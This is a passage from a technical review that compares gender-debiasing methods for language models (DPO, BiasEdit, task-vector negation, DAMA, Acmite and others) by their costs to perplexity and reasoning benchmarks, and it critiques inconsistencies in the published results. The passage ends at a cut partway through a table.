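The damage PCGU causes can be traced to its training data. To fit the method, Dige and colleagues turned BBQ questions into a choice between the letters A and B, and raised the probability of the letter for the less stereotyped answer. When prompted to continue a sentence about socialism, the debiased LLaMA-2 repeated itself and inserted "B B B". When PCGU updated more of the weights, the model produced strings of As and Bs.

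The effect of the scaling factor λ largely matches what the quadratic approximation would lead us to expect. On LLaMA-2, bias fell steadily as λ increased. Perplexity rose only moderately until λ reached 0.6 or 0.8, then rose sharply.

### Preference training near a reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. In the experiments by Dige and colleagues, the preferred reply y₊ was the anti-stereotypical StereoSet sentence and the rejected reply y₋ was the stereotypical one. A frozen copy of the base model serves as the reference. The standard loss for each pair is

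loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊)) − ln(π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋)) ] )

π and π_ref are the probabilities under the trained model and the reference, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred reply more than the reference does. Once the margin is large, the loss flattens, and further training changes the model little. A higher β makes this happen sooner, so the model stays closer to the reference.

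This safeguard has two gaps. The loss compares the models only on the preference pairs, so it doesn't measure changes in how the model handles science questions or ordinary prose. It also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so training can reduce the loss while making both replies less likely.

DPO raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2 by only 1%, but raised that of the three OPT models by 12% to 16%. OPT 6.7B also lost a third of its TriviaQA score. Training with a reference model, as DPO does, therefore does not guarantee that unrelated abilities will survive.

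### Prompts and activation steering

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so its side effects disappear when the developer removes the prompt. Until then, the prompt can influence every answer. Lan and colleagues group prompting methods into fairness prompts, debiasing instructions and prompts for explicit reasoning.

Self-Debias adds a sentence such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" to the input and records which tokens become more likely. It then lowers the probability of those tokens in the normal output. Tokens can also become more likely for reasons unrelated to gender bias, and Self-Debias suppresses those too.

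The simplest form of activation steering, x′ = x − αv, shifts every token's activation by the same amount, including those in an arithmetic problem. Directional ablation instead applies the projection formula at every layer, so it changes each vector only to the extent that the vector points along v. Other methods make narrower changes. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), for example, identifies individual neurons that contribute to bias and alters only those. Narrower changes should damage other abilities less, provided that the altered neurons or directions do little besides contribute to bias.

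### Five early methods side by side

The survey by Meade and colleagues tested five of these methods on the same models: CDA, INLP, SentenceDebias, Self-Debias and dropout. Dropout trains the model further on Wikipedia while randomly switching off more of its internal signals than usual. This is meant to keep the model from learning unwanted associations.

The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2 and BERT-base. Perplexity is measured on a tenth of WikiText-2, the stereotype score is for gender, and the GLUE averages are from models fine-tuned on each task.

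| Method | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 stereotype score | GPT-2 GLUE | BERT pseudo-perplexity | BERT GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.2 | 62.65 | 73.01 | 4.47 | 77.74 |
| Self-Debias | 31.9 | 60.84 | – | 5.49 | – |
| CDA | 35.3 | 64.02 | 74.21 | 4.10 | 77.52 |
| Dropout | 37.4 | 63.35 | 73.16 | 4.20 | 76.28 |
| INLP | 42.5 | 60.17 | 73.06 | 6.15 | 76.76 |
| SentenceDebias | 65.5 | 56.05 | 72.63 | 4.48 | 77.81 |

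SentenceDebias reduced GPT-2's stereotype score the most but more than doubled its perplexity. The other results don't show the same tradeoff. CDA and dropout raised perplexity by 17% and 24% while making the stereotype score slightly worse. On BERT, SentenceDebias left pseudo-perplexity almost unchanged. Its benefit to GPT-2 also varied across tests. On CrowS-Pairs, it improved GPT-2's score by only 0.76 points, or two of the 262 gender pairs.

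LMS missed some of the damage. INLP raised GPT-2's perplexity by 41%, yet its LMS rose slightly, from 91.01 to 91.62.

BERT's pseudo-perplexity fell from 4.47 to 4.10 after CDA. Meade and colleagues suggest this is because CDA gave the model extra training on Wikipedia, the source of the test text. The dropout results support this explanation, since dropout also lowered pseudo-perplexity and involved the same kind of extra training without any swapped words.

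More support comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023), which tested how well gender-debiased models recall facts. Debiased versions of GPT-2 often improved on all four datasets, which the paper attributes to facts in the Wikipedia text used for training. These results come from single runs, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

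Extra Wikipedia training can't be the full explanation, though, because it made GPT-2's perplexity worse. Dropout raised perplexity even more than CDA did, so CDA's swapped sentences were probably not the main cause. Most of the harm may have come from the training itself, perhaps from its settings or the format of the text.

### What fine-tuning hides

The GLUE averages barely changed, even for the GPT-2 model whose perplexity had doubled. Meade and colleagues conclude that debiasing did not irreparably damage the models' representations, and that fine-tuning helped the models relearn what a task required. If a projection has removed a direction that later layers relied on, fine-tuning can train those layers to get the same information from elsewhere in the vector. Classifying a sentence also requires much less information than predicting the next word.

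The biography experiment in *LEACE* suggests that retraining can bring back bias along with accuracy. Refitting the profession classifier to the altered vectors raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, which recovered 0.8 of the 2 points lost. But the gap between men and women also rose from 0.084 to 0.158, about two thirds of the way back to its original size. GLUE does not measure gender bias, so good GLUE scores after fine-tuning aren't evidence that a model is still debiased.

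A stable GLUE score means that a debiased model is still a good starting point for further training. Someone who plans to use the model without further training needs tests that don't require it, such as perplexity and ARC.

There is also reason to doubt the most extreme example of recovery. Liu and colleagues report a normal GLUE average for the smallest GPT-2 after INLP, despite a perplexity of about 67 quadrillion. Meade and colleagues measured a perplexity of 42.5 for the same method and model, also on WikiText-2. The two papers' GLUE averages for the base model, INLP and SentenceDebias match to two decimal places, so Liu and colleagues probably took theirs from Meade and colleagues' survey. If so, the GLUE scores belong to the mildly damaged models, and nobody has shown that the collapsed ones could recover. The large difference in perplexity also suggests that implementation errors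 can cause damage that readers then blame on debiasing.

### Is the damage inevitable?

Balancing the pronouns makes a small rise in perplexity unavoidable, but the dispute is over the much larger losses that many experiments find.

Liu and colleagues argue that these are avoidable. They trace a model's gender bias to two sources, errors in the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and errors in the layers above. If x and k are the current embeddings and layers, and x₀ and k₀ are the unbiased ones, the total bias splits into two parts:

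E[Y | x, k] − E[Y | x₀, k₀] = (E[Y | x, k] − E[Y | x₀, k]) + (E[Y | x₀, k] − E[Y | x₀, k₀])

Correcting only the embeddings removes the first part and leaves the layers untouched, so Liu and colleagues conclude that performance is safe.

The equation is correct, since it only adds and subtracts the same term, but it doesn't support that conclusion because Y stands for the model's prediction of gender, and the argument contains no term for how well the model predicts other words. The layers above the embeddings learned to work with the old ones, so changing the embeddings can disrupt those layers even if their weights stay fixed.

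The method also affects words it doesn't target. GPT-2 splits "jeweler" and "entertainer" into two tokens each, with the same second token. The method gives this shared token the average of its debiased vectors, and this change affects every other word that contains the token.

Perplexity rose by 4% on the smallest GPT-2 and by about 1% on the largest, but doubled on the medium one. The method can therefore debias a model with only a small increase in perplexity, but it is unclear from these results when it will do so.

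The study by Shrestha and Srinivasan at first seems to contradict this. They trained three masked models to match the real share of men and women in each profession, and the loss on general text rose by 12% to 56%. Their main objective was an "adaptive" loss that weights groups of professions differently as training goes on. They also tried adding a language-modelling loss as a retention term, and replacing the adaptive loss with a simpler loss that weights all professions equally. The table shows the rise in loss on WikiText-103, with the remaining bias in brackets (the target is zero).

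| Model | Adaptive loss | Adaptive plus language-modelling loss | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 15.4% (0.036) | 4.7% (0.043) | 5.0% (0.039) |
| BERT-base | 12.2% (0.044) | 7.1% (0.045) | 4.6% (0.048) |
| BERT-large | 52.8% (0.030) | 21.6% (0.027) | 11.4% (0.030) |

The language-modelling loss recovered between about 40% and 70% of the damage and changed the remaining bias only slightly, even though it used only short template sentences from the debiasing data rather than general text. But the simpler objective did even better on both BERT models, without any retention term. The 56% figure therefore reflects the damage from one training objective and is little evidence of how much damage debiasing must cause.

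Experiments with parts of speech in *LEACE* separate necessary from unnecessary damage more clearly. The base LLaMA 7B had a loss of 0.69 bits per byte, and deleting random directions at every layer didn't change it. Deleting part-of-speech information with LEACE raised the loss to 1.73, and an older method called SAL, which also hides the information from every linear classifier, raised it to 3.24. A language model clearly needs to distinguish nouns from verbs, so some of the increase is unavoidable. But more than half of the increase under SAL was avoidable, because LEACE hid the same information from every linear classifier without it.

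Gender probably works the same way on a smaller scale. Removing every trace of it from a model must hurt performance wherever a text states someone's gender, and 2DAMA, the successor to DAMA, is designed to preserve that information. Apart from this harm, no experiment here shows that a large loss of capability is necessary, and several achieved similar debiasing with a much smaller loss.

### Does cheap debiasing leave the bias in place?

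Some fine-tuning does very little damage to other abilities, possibly because it changes what a model expresses more than what it has learned. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that fine-tuning has this effect. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with LoRA on more than 12,000 examples from common bias datasets. They then had the models continue prompts such as "My friend is a nurse" and counted the male, female and neutral continuations.

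Llama's score for "electrician" moved from −0.90 to −0.17 on a scale from −1 (always male) to 1 (always female). MMLU scores changed little, by between −1.3 and +0.5 points across the three models. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, one model gained 2.6 points and the others lost 1.4 and 3.2.

Gender associations remained inside the model after fine-tuning. Bouchouchi and colleagues projected Llama's activations onto a gender direction and measured how far apart the professions lay. Fine-tuning reduced the spread, but it remained larger than the spread along random directions. Asking the model to describe people as was common in the 1950s brought the stereotypes back almost in full. But even an unbiased model should be able to describe the gender roles of the 1950s, so this result may not show remaining bias. The bedtime stories are stronger evidence, because fine-tuning failed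 to reduce stereotypes there even though the prompts did not ask for them.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) finds a similar pattern in commercial models. Safety-trained models avoided stereotypes on tasks that looked like bias tests but showed them on other tasks.

This kind of training may do little damage to other abilities because it leaves intact the representations they depend on. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. SentenceDebias and INLP both erase information, and both did a lot of damage to GPT-2, which fits the hypothesis. But LEACE erased gender from BERT's vectors and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B with LoRA almost doubled its perplexity, so leaving the associations encoded is evidently not enough to prevent damage.

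Bouchouchi and colleagues have already done most of the work needed to test this hypothesis directly. Directional ablation lowered Llama's gender polarisation for professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about as far as fine-tuning did. If the hypothesis is right, the ablated model should do worse than the fine-tuned one on perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K, even though the two are about equally biased.

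## Which current methods lose the most on reasoning tests?

Reasoning scores fall most with BiasEdit, which edits a model's weights, and task-vector negation, which subtracts a "bias vector" from them. Each has lowered some models' scores by more than 30 points on a single test. Preference training has lowered scores by anywhere from 0 to 13 points, even on the same model. A few methods barely lower scores, but most of these also left the model's bias almost unchanged, so they are weak evidence that debiasing preserves reasoning ability.

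### Six methods on three models

Lan and colleagues compared their own method, Acmite, which trains a LoRA adapter, with five others on Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Among the others, BiasDPO and GenderAlign train a model to prefer unbiased replies to biased ones, SynDebias fine-tunes a model on synthetic examples, and DSO steers the activations of a model's attention heads.

The table gives each base model's score and the change in percentage points after debiasing. ARC here means ARC-Challenge.

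| Model | Test | Base score | BiasEdit | GenderAlign | BiasDPO | SynDebias | DSO | Acmite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | ARC | 61.3% | −23.6 | −5.2 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | GSM8K | 80.9% | −4.4 | 0.0 | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | PIQA | 77.2% | −18.1 | −3.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ARC | 55.4% | −24.7 | −4.1 | −5.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
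| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 79.6% | −5.2 | −0.2 | +3.1 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIQA | 69.6% | −1.4 | −3.8 | −2.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 62.5% | −2.2 | −7.5 | −7.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 84.2% | −22.1 | −6.5 | −4.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIQA | 79.9% | −0.8 | −8.8 | −12.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

BiasEdit lost an average of 11.4 points over all nine results, GenderAlign lost 4.4, and BiasDPO lost 3.2. Acmite lost 0.4, and SynDebias and DSO each lost less than 0.1.

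The same method can affect models very differently. BiasDPO changed Phi-4-mini's scores by a point or less, so it would have seemed harmless in a study of that model alone. But it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on all three tests. On Qwen3-4B, it lowered the ARC score by 5.9 points and raised the GSM8K score by 3.1.

SynDebias and DSO scored within about half a point of the base model on ARC. Half a point is a net change of six questions out of 1,172, which chance could easily produce.

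### Acmite's router

Acmite's low cost depends on a router that switches the adapter off for most inputs. Lan and colleagues collected 3,953 short descriptions of gender stereotypes, such as the belief that women lack technical competence. A small text encoder turns each input into a vector and compares it with the vectors of all the descriptions. The adapter is active only if

max cos(e(x), e(B_i)) ≥ 0.60

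Here e(x) is the vector of the input, e(B_i) is the vector of description i, and the cosine measures how similar the two vectors are. If no description is similar enough to the input, the unchanged base model generates the output.

Lan and colleagues also tested Phi-4-mini with the adapter always on:

| Test | Base model | Adapter always on | With router | Questions with the adapter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
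| ARC-Challenge | 61.3% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 0.96% |
| GSM8K | 80.9% | 77.7% | 81.2% | 0.96% |
| PIQA | 77.2% | 69.2% | 76.9% | 9.25% |

Without the router, Acmite's adapter lowered scores by 5.0 points on average, compared with 2.8 for GenderAlign on the same model. Putting the same kind of router in front of other adapters or steering methods would probably reduce their measured losses too.

The effect of routing on a test score is easy to calculate:

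loss with router = share of questions routed to the adapter × loss on those questions

The adapter was on for only 0.96% of ARC questions, so getting every one of them wrong would lower the score by less than one point. The routed ARC score is therefore a weak test of the adapter's effect. The PIQA results fit the formula well. With a lower threshold of 0.55, the adapter was on for 23% of PIQA questions and the score fell by 1.8 points, which is 23% of the 7.9 points lost with the adapter always on.

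The routed score matters to users because someone who asks Acmite a school science question will almost always get the base model's answer, which debiasing doesn't affect. But a request for help with a female engineer's tax calculation might activate the adapter, and ARC has very few questions of that kind. A better test would use reasoning problems that activate the adapter, such as arithmetic about nurses and engineers, and compare the scores with the adapter on and off.

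Acmite's loss of 3.2 points on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, or about 42 questions, doesn't fit this account. The router uses only the input, so it should select the same questions for every model. It turned the adapter on for 0.96% of questions across ARC-Challenge and GSM8K, or about 24. Even if all 24 were in GSM8K and all changed from right to wrong, the loss would be only 1.8 points. Either the adapter was on more often in that run, or something else differed between the two runs.

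### Eight methods on ARC

Pan and colleagues compared their method, KnowBias, with seven others. KnowBias looks for neurons that help a model recognise biased statements, then multiplies their activations by 2 to 3.5 while the model runs. It changes 138 to 723 neurons, depending on the model.

The table shows the change in ARC-Challenge accuracy. Where a method has separate versions for gender, race and religion, the figures are for gender.

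| Method | What it does | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | | 54.3% | 87.8% | 61.1% |
| BiasEdit | Edits selected weights | −23.1 | −28.5 | −18.2 |
| BiasAware PEFT | Fine-tunes a small share of the weights | −14.8 | −23.7 | −21.6 |
| Self-Debiasing | Prompts the model again to remove bias | −5.6 | −17.6 | −9.5 |
| ReGiFT | Fine-tunes on a stronger model's reasoning | −3.5 | −5.9 | −4.6 |
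| CRISPR | Switches off "bias neurons" | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.9 |
| FairSteer | Steers activations | +0.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| LFTF | Fine-tunes one block of layers | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| KnowBias | Strengthens selected neurons | +2.6 | −2.3 | −2.6 |

Self-Debiasing does not change the model's weights, but it still lowered scores by up to 17.6 points in the comparison by Pan and colleagues. Part of that loss may come from the 30-token limit on answers, because a model that began by discussing fairness could have run out of tokens before it answered. The debiasing prompts that Oba and colleagues tested also lowered some scores on COPA and HellaSwag.

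KnowBias also lowered the scores of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B by between 1.5 and 3.8 points on all four tests (ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and COPA). Pan and colleagues describe its effect as "minimal utility degradation" and mark only losses of at least 5% of the base score, of which KnowBias has none. Across the three models, however, four of its losses were between 4.8% and 5.0% of the base score, so they would have been marked under a slightly lower threshold.

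The paper's appendix gives 95% confidence intervals. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 61.1 ± 0.9 on ARC-Challenge before KnowBias and 58.4 ± 0.4 afterwards. Pan and colleagues ran each test at least ten times with randomly sampled answers, and the intervals cover only the variation between those runs. They therefore show that KnowBias lowered accuracy on these questions, but not whether it would do so on others.

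### Why the results for BiasEdit disagree

In tests by Pan and colleagues, BiasEdit lowered OpenBookQA accuracy by 18 to 22 points on three models. *BiasEdit*, the paper that introduced the method, reports much smaller losses. Llama 3 8B lost 4.8 points on BoolQ and 1.9 on OpenBookQA, and no other loss on those two tests or COPA exceeded 1.4 points for any of the paper's four models.

Poor tuning could explain part of this gap, because both comparisons with large losses come from teams promoting a competing method. *BiasEdit* chose which layers to edit for each model separately, and found that editing the lowest layers harmed language modelling more than editing the upper ones. Pan and colleagues kept the original settings for every rival method, while Lan and colleagues list training settings only for Acmite. *BiasEdit* did not cover Phi-4-mini or Qwen3-4B, so neither team could copy published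 settings for those models.

The number of edits may also differ. BiasEdit processes test examples in batches and produces a separate edited model for each batch. The original capability scores are averages over six of these models, two each for gender, race and religion. A team that wants a single debiased model for all tests might apply more edits to it, which would probably do more damage.

The test format may also explain why Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.2 points on ARC-Challenge in one comparison and 18.2 in the other. Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, while Pan and colleagues had the model write its answers. This explanation would fit the model's large loss on GSM8K, where it also has to write its answers.

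However, these explanations don't account for BiasEdit's losses. Both teams found that it lowered Qwen3-4B's ARC-Challenge score, by 24.7 and 28.5 points, despite using different test formats. In the original paper, debiasing for gender also lowered the language modelling score (LMS) by 13.4 points on Llama 3 8B and 8.8 on Mistral 7B, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "little to no impact".

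*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* supports the Llama figure, with an LMS loss of 13.6 points across all types of bias. Its results table lists that loss under Mistral, but the ICAT scores are consistent with the LMS values only if the Llama and Mistral LMS columns are swapped.

The exact size of BiasEdit's damage to reasoning is uncertain. Pan and colleagues report that it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on COPA from 86.2% to 49.6%, which is no better than guessing. Yet the model's gender bias scores barely changed, going from 0.783 to 0.782 on CrowS-Pairs and from −0.947 to −0.949 on disambiguated BBQ questions. An edit that lowers COPA accuracy this much should also change the bias scores, so the bias and capability results may come from different edited versions of the model.

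Pan and colleagues found that BiasEdit lowered Gemma-3-4B's ARC-Challenge score by only 1.3 points. However, it also changed the CrowS-Pairs gender score by less than 0.001, so this is not an example of effective debiasing with little loss in reasoning performance.

### Task vectors and preference training

Xu, He and colleagues (2025) compared debiasing methods in *BiasFreeBench* without promoting one of their own. They tested capability after four kinds of training, which covered race, religion and profession as well as gender. The methods were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on anti-stereotypical replies; Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness; DPO; and task-vector negation.

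| Model | Test | Base score | SFT | DPO | Safe RLHF | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BoolQ | 85.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 | −2.0 | −22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | COPA | 94% | 0 | −1 | +3 | −34 |
| Mistral 7B | BoolQ | 82.0% | 0.0 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −11.0 |
| Mistral 7B | COPA | 95% | 0 | 0 | +1 | −34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BoolQ | 85.1% | 0.0 | +0.3 | +2.1 | −14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | COPA | 93% | +1 | +1 | 0 | −13 |
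| DeepSeek 7B | BoolQ | 82.1% | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −11.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | COPA | 94% | −2 | −2 | −1 | −15 |

The COPA scores are all whole numbers, which suggests that Xu and colleagues used the 100-question version. If so, each point is one question, and the changes of up to three points under the other methods mean little. The task vector's losses of 13 to 34 questions are far too large to be due to chance. The task vector also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, from about 0.30 to between 0.09 and 0.25.

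Dige and colleagues are more positive about task vectors, claiming "minimum deterioration in model performance and perplexity" in their abstract. Their results for LLaMA-2 7B don't support this claim, since the model's average over six commonsense tests, including both parts of ARC, fell by 8.2 points. That drop is still smaller than most of the losses in *BiasFreeBench*.

The strength of the intervention probably explains much of the difference. Dige and colleagues built their task vector with LoRA, which changes the model less freely than full fine-tuning, and subtracted 60% of it from LLaMA-2. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights and subtracted the whole vector. Xu and colleagues' results show how much task-vector negation reduces capability at full strength, but a weaker setting might have reduced it much less.

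The results for preference training also conflict. Llama-3.1-8B got one fewer COPA question right after DPO in *BiasFreeBench*, but after BiasDPO it lost 7.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 12.7 on PIQA in the comparison by Lan and colleagues. Xu and colleagues used 8,497 training examples based on StereoSet, and they note that the BiasDPO dataset has only about 1,000. Repeating a small dataset many times could do more harm, but Lan and colleagues don't report the training settings needed to confirm this.

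The tests also differ. Neither BoolQ nor COPA requires a long chain of reasoning, so Xu and colleagues might have found larger losses from DPO if they had used GSM8K.

The same gap weakens the results for BiasUnlearn, the method introduced in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. It lowered Llama 3 8B's gender stereotype score from 75.3 to 54.7 and reduced its language modeling score (LMS) by less than two points. This is one of the best combinations of strong debiasing and small LMS loss in the literature, but the method trains the model on other StereoSet examples in the same format as the test.

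To check general ability, the paper tested the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on six classification tasks, such as judging sentiment and grammar, with 200 examples each. No F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.03. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.11 and 0.15 points out of 10.

These tests barely measure reasoning. MT-Bench covers several subjects but combines them into one score based on another model's judgement. The classification task closest to reasoning tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Both models had F1 scores below 0.25 on it before debiasing, so their scores had little room to fall. The paper includes no results for ARC, GSM8K or similar tests.

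### Low cost and little debiasing

Comparing methods by capability alone favours those that do the least to reduce bias. In the comparison by Lan and colleagues, SynDebias and DSO lost the least capability. SynDebias made all three models slightly more stereotyped on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and DSO left most scores on those two tests almost unchanged.

Pan and colleagues found the same pattern with different methods. FairSteer and LFTF did not lower ARC-Challenge accuracy on any of the three models. They also had the two worst average ranks for reducing bias on every model, across gender, race and religion.

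Llama-3.1-8B shows how poorly cost and benefit can match. The last column of the table gives the average change on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and PIQA.

| Method | CrowS-Pairs (target 50) | Stereotype score (target 50) | LMS | Average capability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 | 70.7 | 94.0 | – |
| DSO | 63.4 | 70.7 | 94.0 | +0.1 |
| SynDebias | 64.7 | 74.4 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| Acmite | 59.4 | 68.1 | 94.0 | −1.3 |
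| GenderAlign | 61.6 | 71.7 | 92.9 | −7.6 |
| BiasDPO | 62.8 | 70.2 | 94.0 | −8.0 |
| BiasEdit | 61.3 | 68.6 | 71.5 | −8.4 |

BiasDPO lost 8.0 points and moved each bias score by less than one point. Acmite reduced bias the most on both tests with a much smaller loss, but its router accounts for much of that result. GenderAlign and BiasEdit reached almost the same CrowS-Pairs score with similar average losses. GenderAlign's losses were spread over all three tests, while BiasEdit's were mostly on GSM8K.

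### Bias scores that improve through damage

The damage BiasEdit does to a model probably explains much of its bias scores. If an edit makes a model guess on some test items and leaves its other answers unchanged, both LMS and the stereotype scores move towards 50.

If guessing caused the whole drop in LMS on Phi-4-mini,

g = (93.92 − 74.61) / (93.92 − 50) = 0.44

Guessing on 44% of CrowS-Pairs items would lower the score from 59.06 to 55.1 without any real debiasing. BiasEdit lowered it to 53.25, so guessing could account for 4.0 points of the 5.8-point improvement.

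The same calculation for Qwen3-4B gives g = 0.56, because LMS fell from 93.19 to 69.11. Guessing alone would then lower the StereoSet stereotype score from 67.5 to 57.8. BiasEdit lowered it to 61.8, the best result of the six methods on that model, so damage alone could explain the whole improvement. This calculation is crude, since real damage rarely splits answers into intact and random ones, but it shows that a better bias score is weak evidence of debiasing when LMS has fallen this far.

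Damage to the model may similarly improve the bias scores of task vectors. Xu and colleagues measure bias with the Bias-Free Score, the percentage of replies that are either anti-stereotypical or don't choose between the people in the question. On BBQ, the task vector raised this score for Llama-3.1-8B from 52.4 to 82.8, while DPO raised it only to 58.6.

Some of the task vector's large lead on BBQ may come from a weaker ability to answer questions. Xu and colleagues used only BBQ's ambiguous questions, so a model that never gives a clear answer would score 100. The large lead also appears only on BBQ. On FairMT-Bench, a test of bias in longer conversations, the task vector scored 80.6 and DPO scored 82.5.

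*BiasFreeBench* also concludes that prompting generally reduces bias more than training does, but it measured general capability only for the trained models. The ARC losses from Self-Debiasing are a reason to run the same capability tests on prompting before calling it the better choice.

### Comparing methods at equal bias reduction

A fairer comparison would adjust the strength of each method until all reach the same bias score, then compare capability. Two methods that Dige and colleagues tested on LLaMA-2 7B roughly meet this condition, since the task vector reduced measured bias by 25.5% and DPO by 27.9%. DPO lost much less capability, dropping 2.3 points on commonsense tests and 1.1 on TriviaQA, compared with 8.2 and 6.1 for the task vector.

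The result was different for OPT 2.7B, where the task vector reduced bias more than DPO did (40% versus 33%). Both methods lost just under 4 points on the commonsense tests, but the task vector lost less on TriviaQA (4.3 points versus 5.6). Results from one model are therefore not enough to rank the two methods.

Pan and colleagues plotted accuracy against StereoSet ICAT scores for several settings of KnowBias and FairSteer, but not for the other six methods. They varied how strongly KnowBias amplified the neurons. For FairSteer, they varied a training setting instead, so the plot doesn't show what happens when FairSteer steers more strongly.

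The choice of bias measure also affects which method looks best. Lan and colleagues plot each method's average capability change against its average percentage improvement on eight measures from the bias tests. Acmite's average improvement for Phi-4-mini is 22.9%, but about two thirds of it comes from the two BBQ bias scores. On a scale from −100 to 100, these moved from −1.59 to −0.46 and from 1.18 to 0.58. The base model's scores were already close to zero, so tiny changes count as improvements of 71% and 51%.

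A fair comparison should match methods by how many points they move a bias score, using a test that none of them trained on. It should exclude any setting where the language modeling score (LMS) falls by more than a few points, since the bias score can't be trusted there. Each method should also get the same number of tuning attempts on each model. If one method uses a router, researchers should test every method with and without it, and report how often the router turns debiasing on.

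## Do larger models lose less?

There is no good evidence that larger models lose less capability when researchers remove gender bias. Two studies of models with up to seven billion parameters conclude that larger models lose less, but in a third, DAMA lowered ARC scores most in the largest of four LLaMA models. In all three studies, the methods also changed the small and large models to different degrees, so none isolates the effect of size.

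### How DAMA edits a model

DAMA changes feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Limisiewicz and colleagues treat each layer as a memory that maps an input vector (the key) to an output vector (the value). DAMA removes the parts of the output that link a stereotyped profession to a pronoun.

To find which layers to edit, they ran LLaMA 7B on prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and saved its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the profession, which hid the job from the model, and restored the saved activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the preference for "he", that layer carries the gender signal. The signal was clearest in the lowest layers at the profession and in layers 18 to 25 at the last word of the prompt. They chose to edit layers 18 to 25 because those seemed to carry less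 factual information about gender.

For each layer, DAMA takes four steps:

1. It runs the stereotyped prompts and records the key at the last token.
2. For each of "he", "she" and "they", it searches for the layer output z that would make the model predict that pronoun.
3. It uses partial least squares, a statistical method related to regression, to find the directions in the layer's output that best predict the differences between those pronoun vectors.
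4. It multiplies the layer's output matrix W by a projection that deletes the first d of these directions.

The search in step 2 minimises

−ln P(o | X) + λ₁ × KL + λ₂ × ‖z‖²

Here o is the pronoun, X is the prompt, and KL measures how much the model's predictions on neutral prompts have changed. The KL term is a retention term, but it affects only the search for pronoun vectors. Step 4 doesn't check how the finished edit affects unrelated text.

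Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the edited matrix maps keys to values with the smallest possible squared error while keeping the deleted directions out of the output for those keys. They conclude that the edit preserves the layer's other associations. But the proof covers only the keys used to fit the edit, while the projection deletes the same directions for every token, including those in a science question.

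The strength of the intervention depends on how many layers it edits and how many directions it deletes in each. On LLaMA 7B, Limisiewicz and colleagues tried 32 to 1,024 directions and various numbers of layers. Raising either number generally reduced bias and increased perplexity. But editing the last two layers, which seem to counteract bias in the base model, increased both bias and perplexity.

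### DAMA on four sizes of LLaMA

The table shows each score before and after DAMA. The last column is the stereotype coefficient a_s from the pronoun test, where the target is zero.

| Model | Perplexity | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Stereotype coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26.1 → 28.9 (+10.7%) | 42.2 → 41.8 (−0.4) | 69.1 → 68.3 (−0.8) | 0.235 → −0.005 |
| LLaMA 13B | 19.8 → 21.0 (+6.1%) | 44.9 → 44.7 (−0.2) | 70.6 → 70.3 (−0.3) | 0.270 → 0.148 |
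| LLaMA 30B | 20.5 → 19.6 (−4.4%) | 47.4 → 45.2 (−2.2) | 72.9 → 71.6 (−1.3) | 0.265 → 0.105 |
| LLaMA 65B | 19.5 → 20.1 (+3.1%) | 44.5 → 40.5 (−4.0) | 73.9 → 67.7 (−6.2) | 0.249 → 0.185 |

Ranking the models by how much they lost gives nearly opposite orders on perplexity and ARC. After debiasing, perplexity worsened most for the 7B model and improved for the 30B model. On both parts of ARC, scores fell more for the two larger models than for the two smaller ones, with the largest drop in the 65B model.

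Limisiewicz and colleagues write that perplexity and downstream performance "do not deteriorate and even slightly improve for some settings" when they apply DAMA to larger models. That is true of the 30B model's perplexity but not of the 65B model's ARC scores.

Sampling error can't explain the 65B result on ARC-Easy. The next table gives the net drop in each model's correct answers and the z value from an unpaired comparison. A paired comparison depends on how many answers changed, so the last column gives the share of changed answers below which the drop would be significant at the 5% level.

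| Model and test | Net questions lost | Unpaired z | Paired loss significant if fewer answers changed than |
|---|---|---|---|
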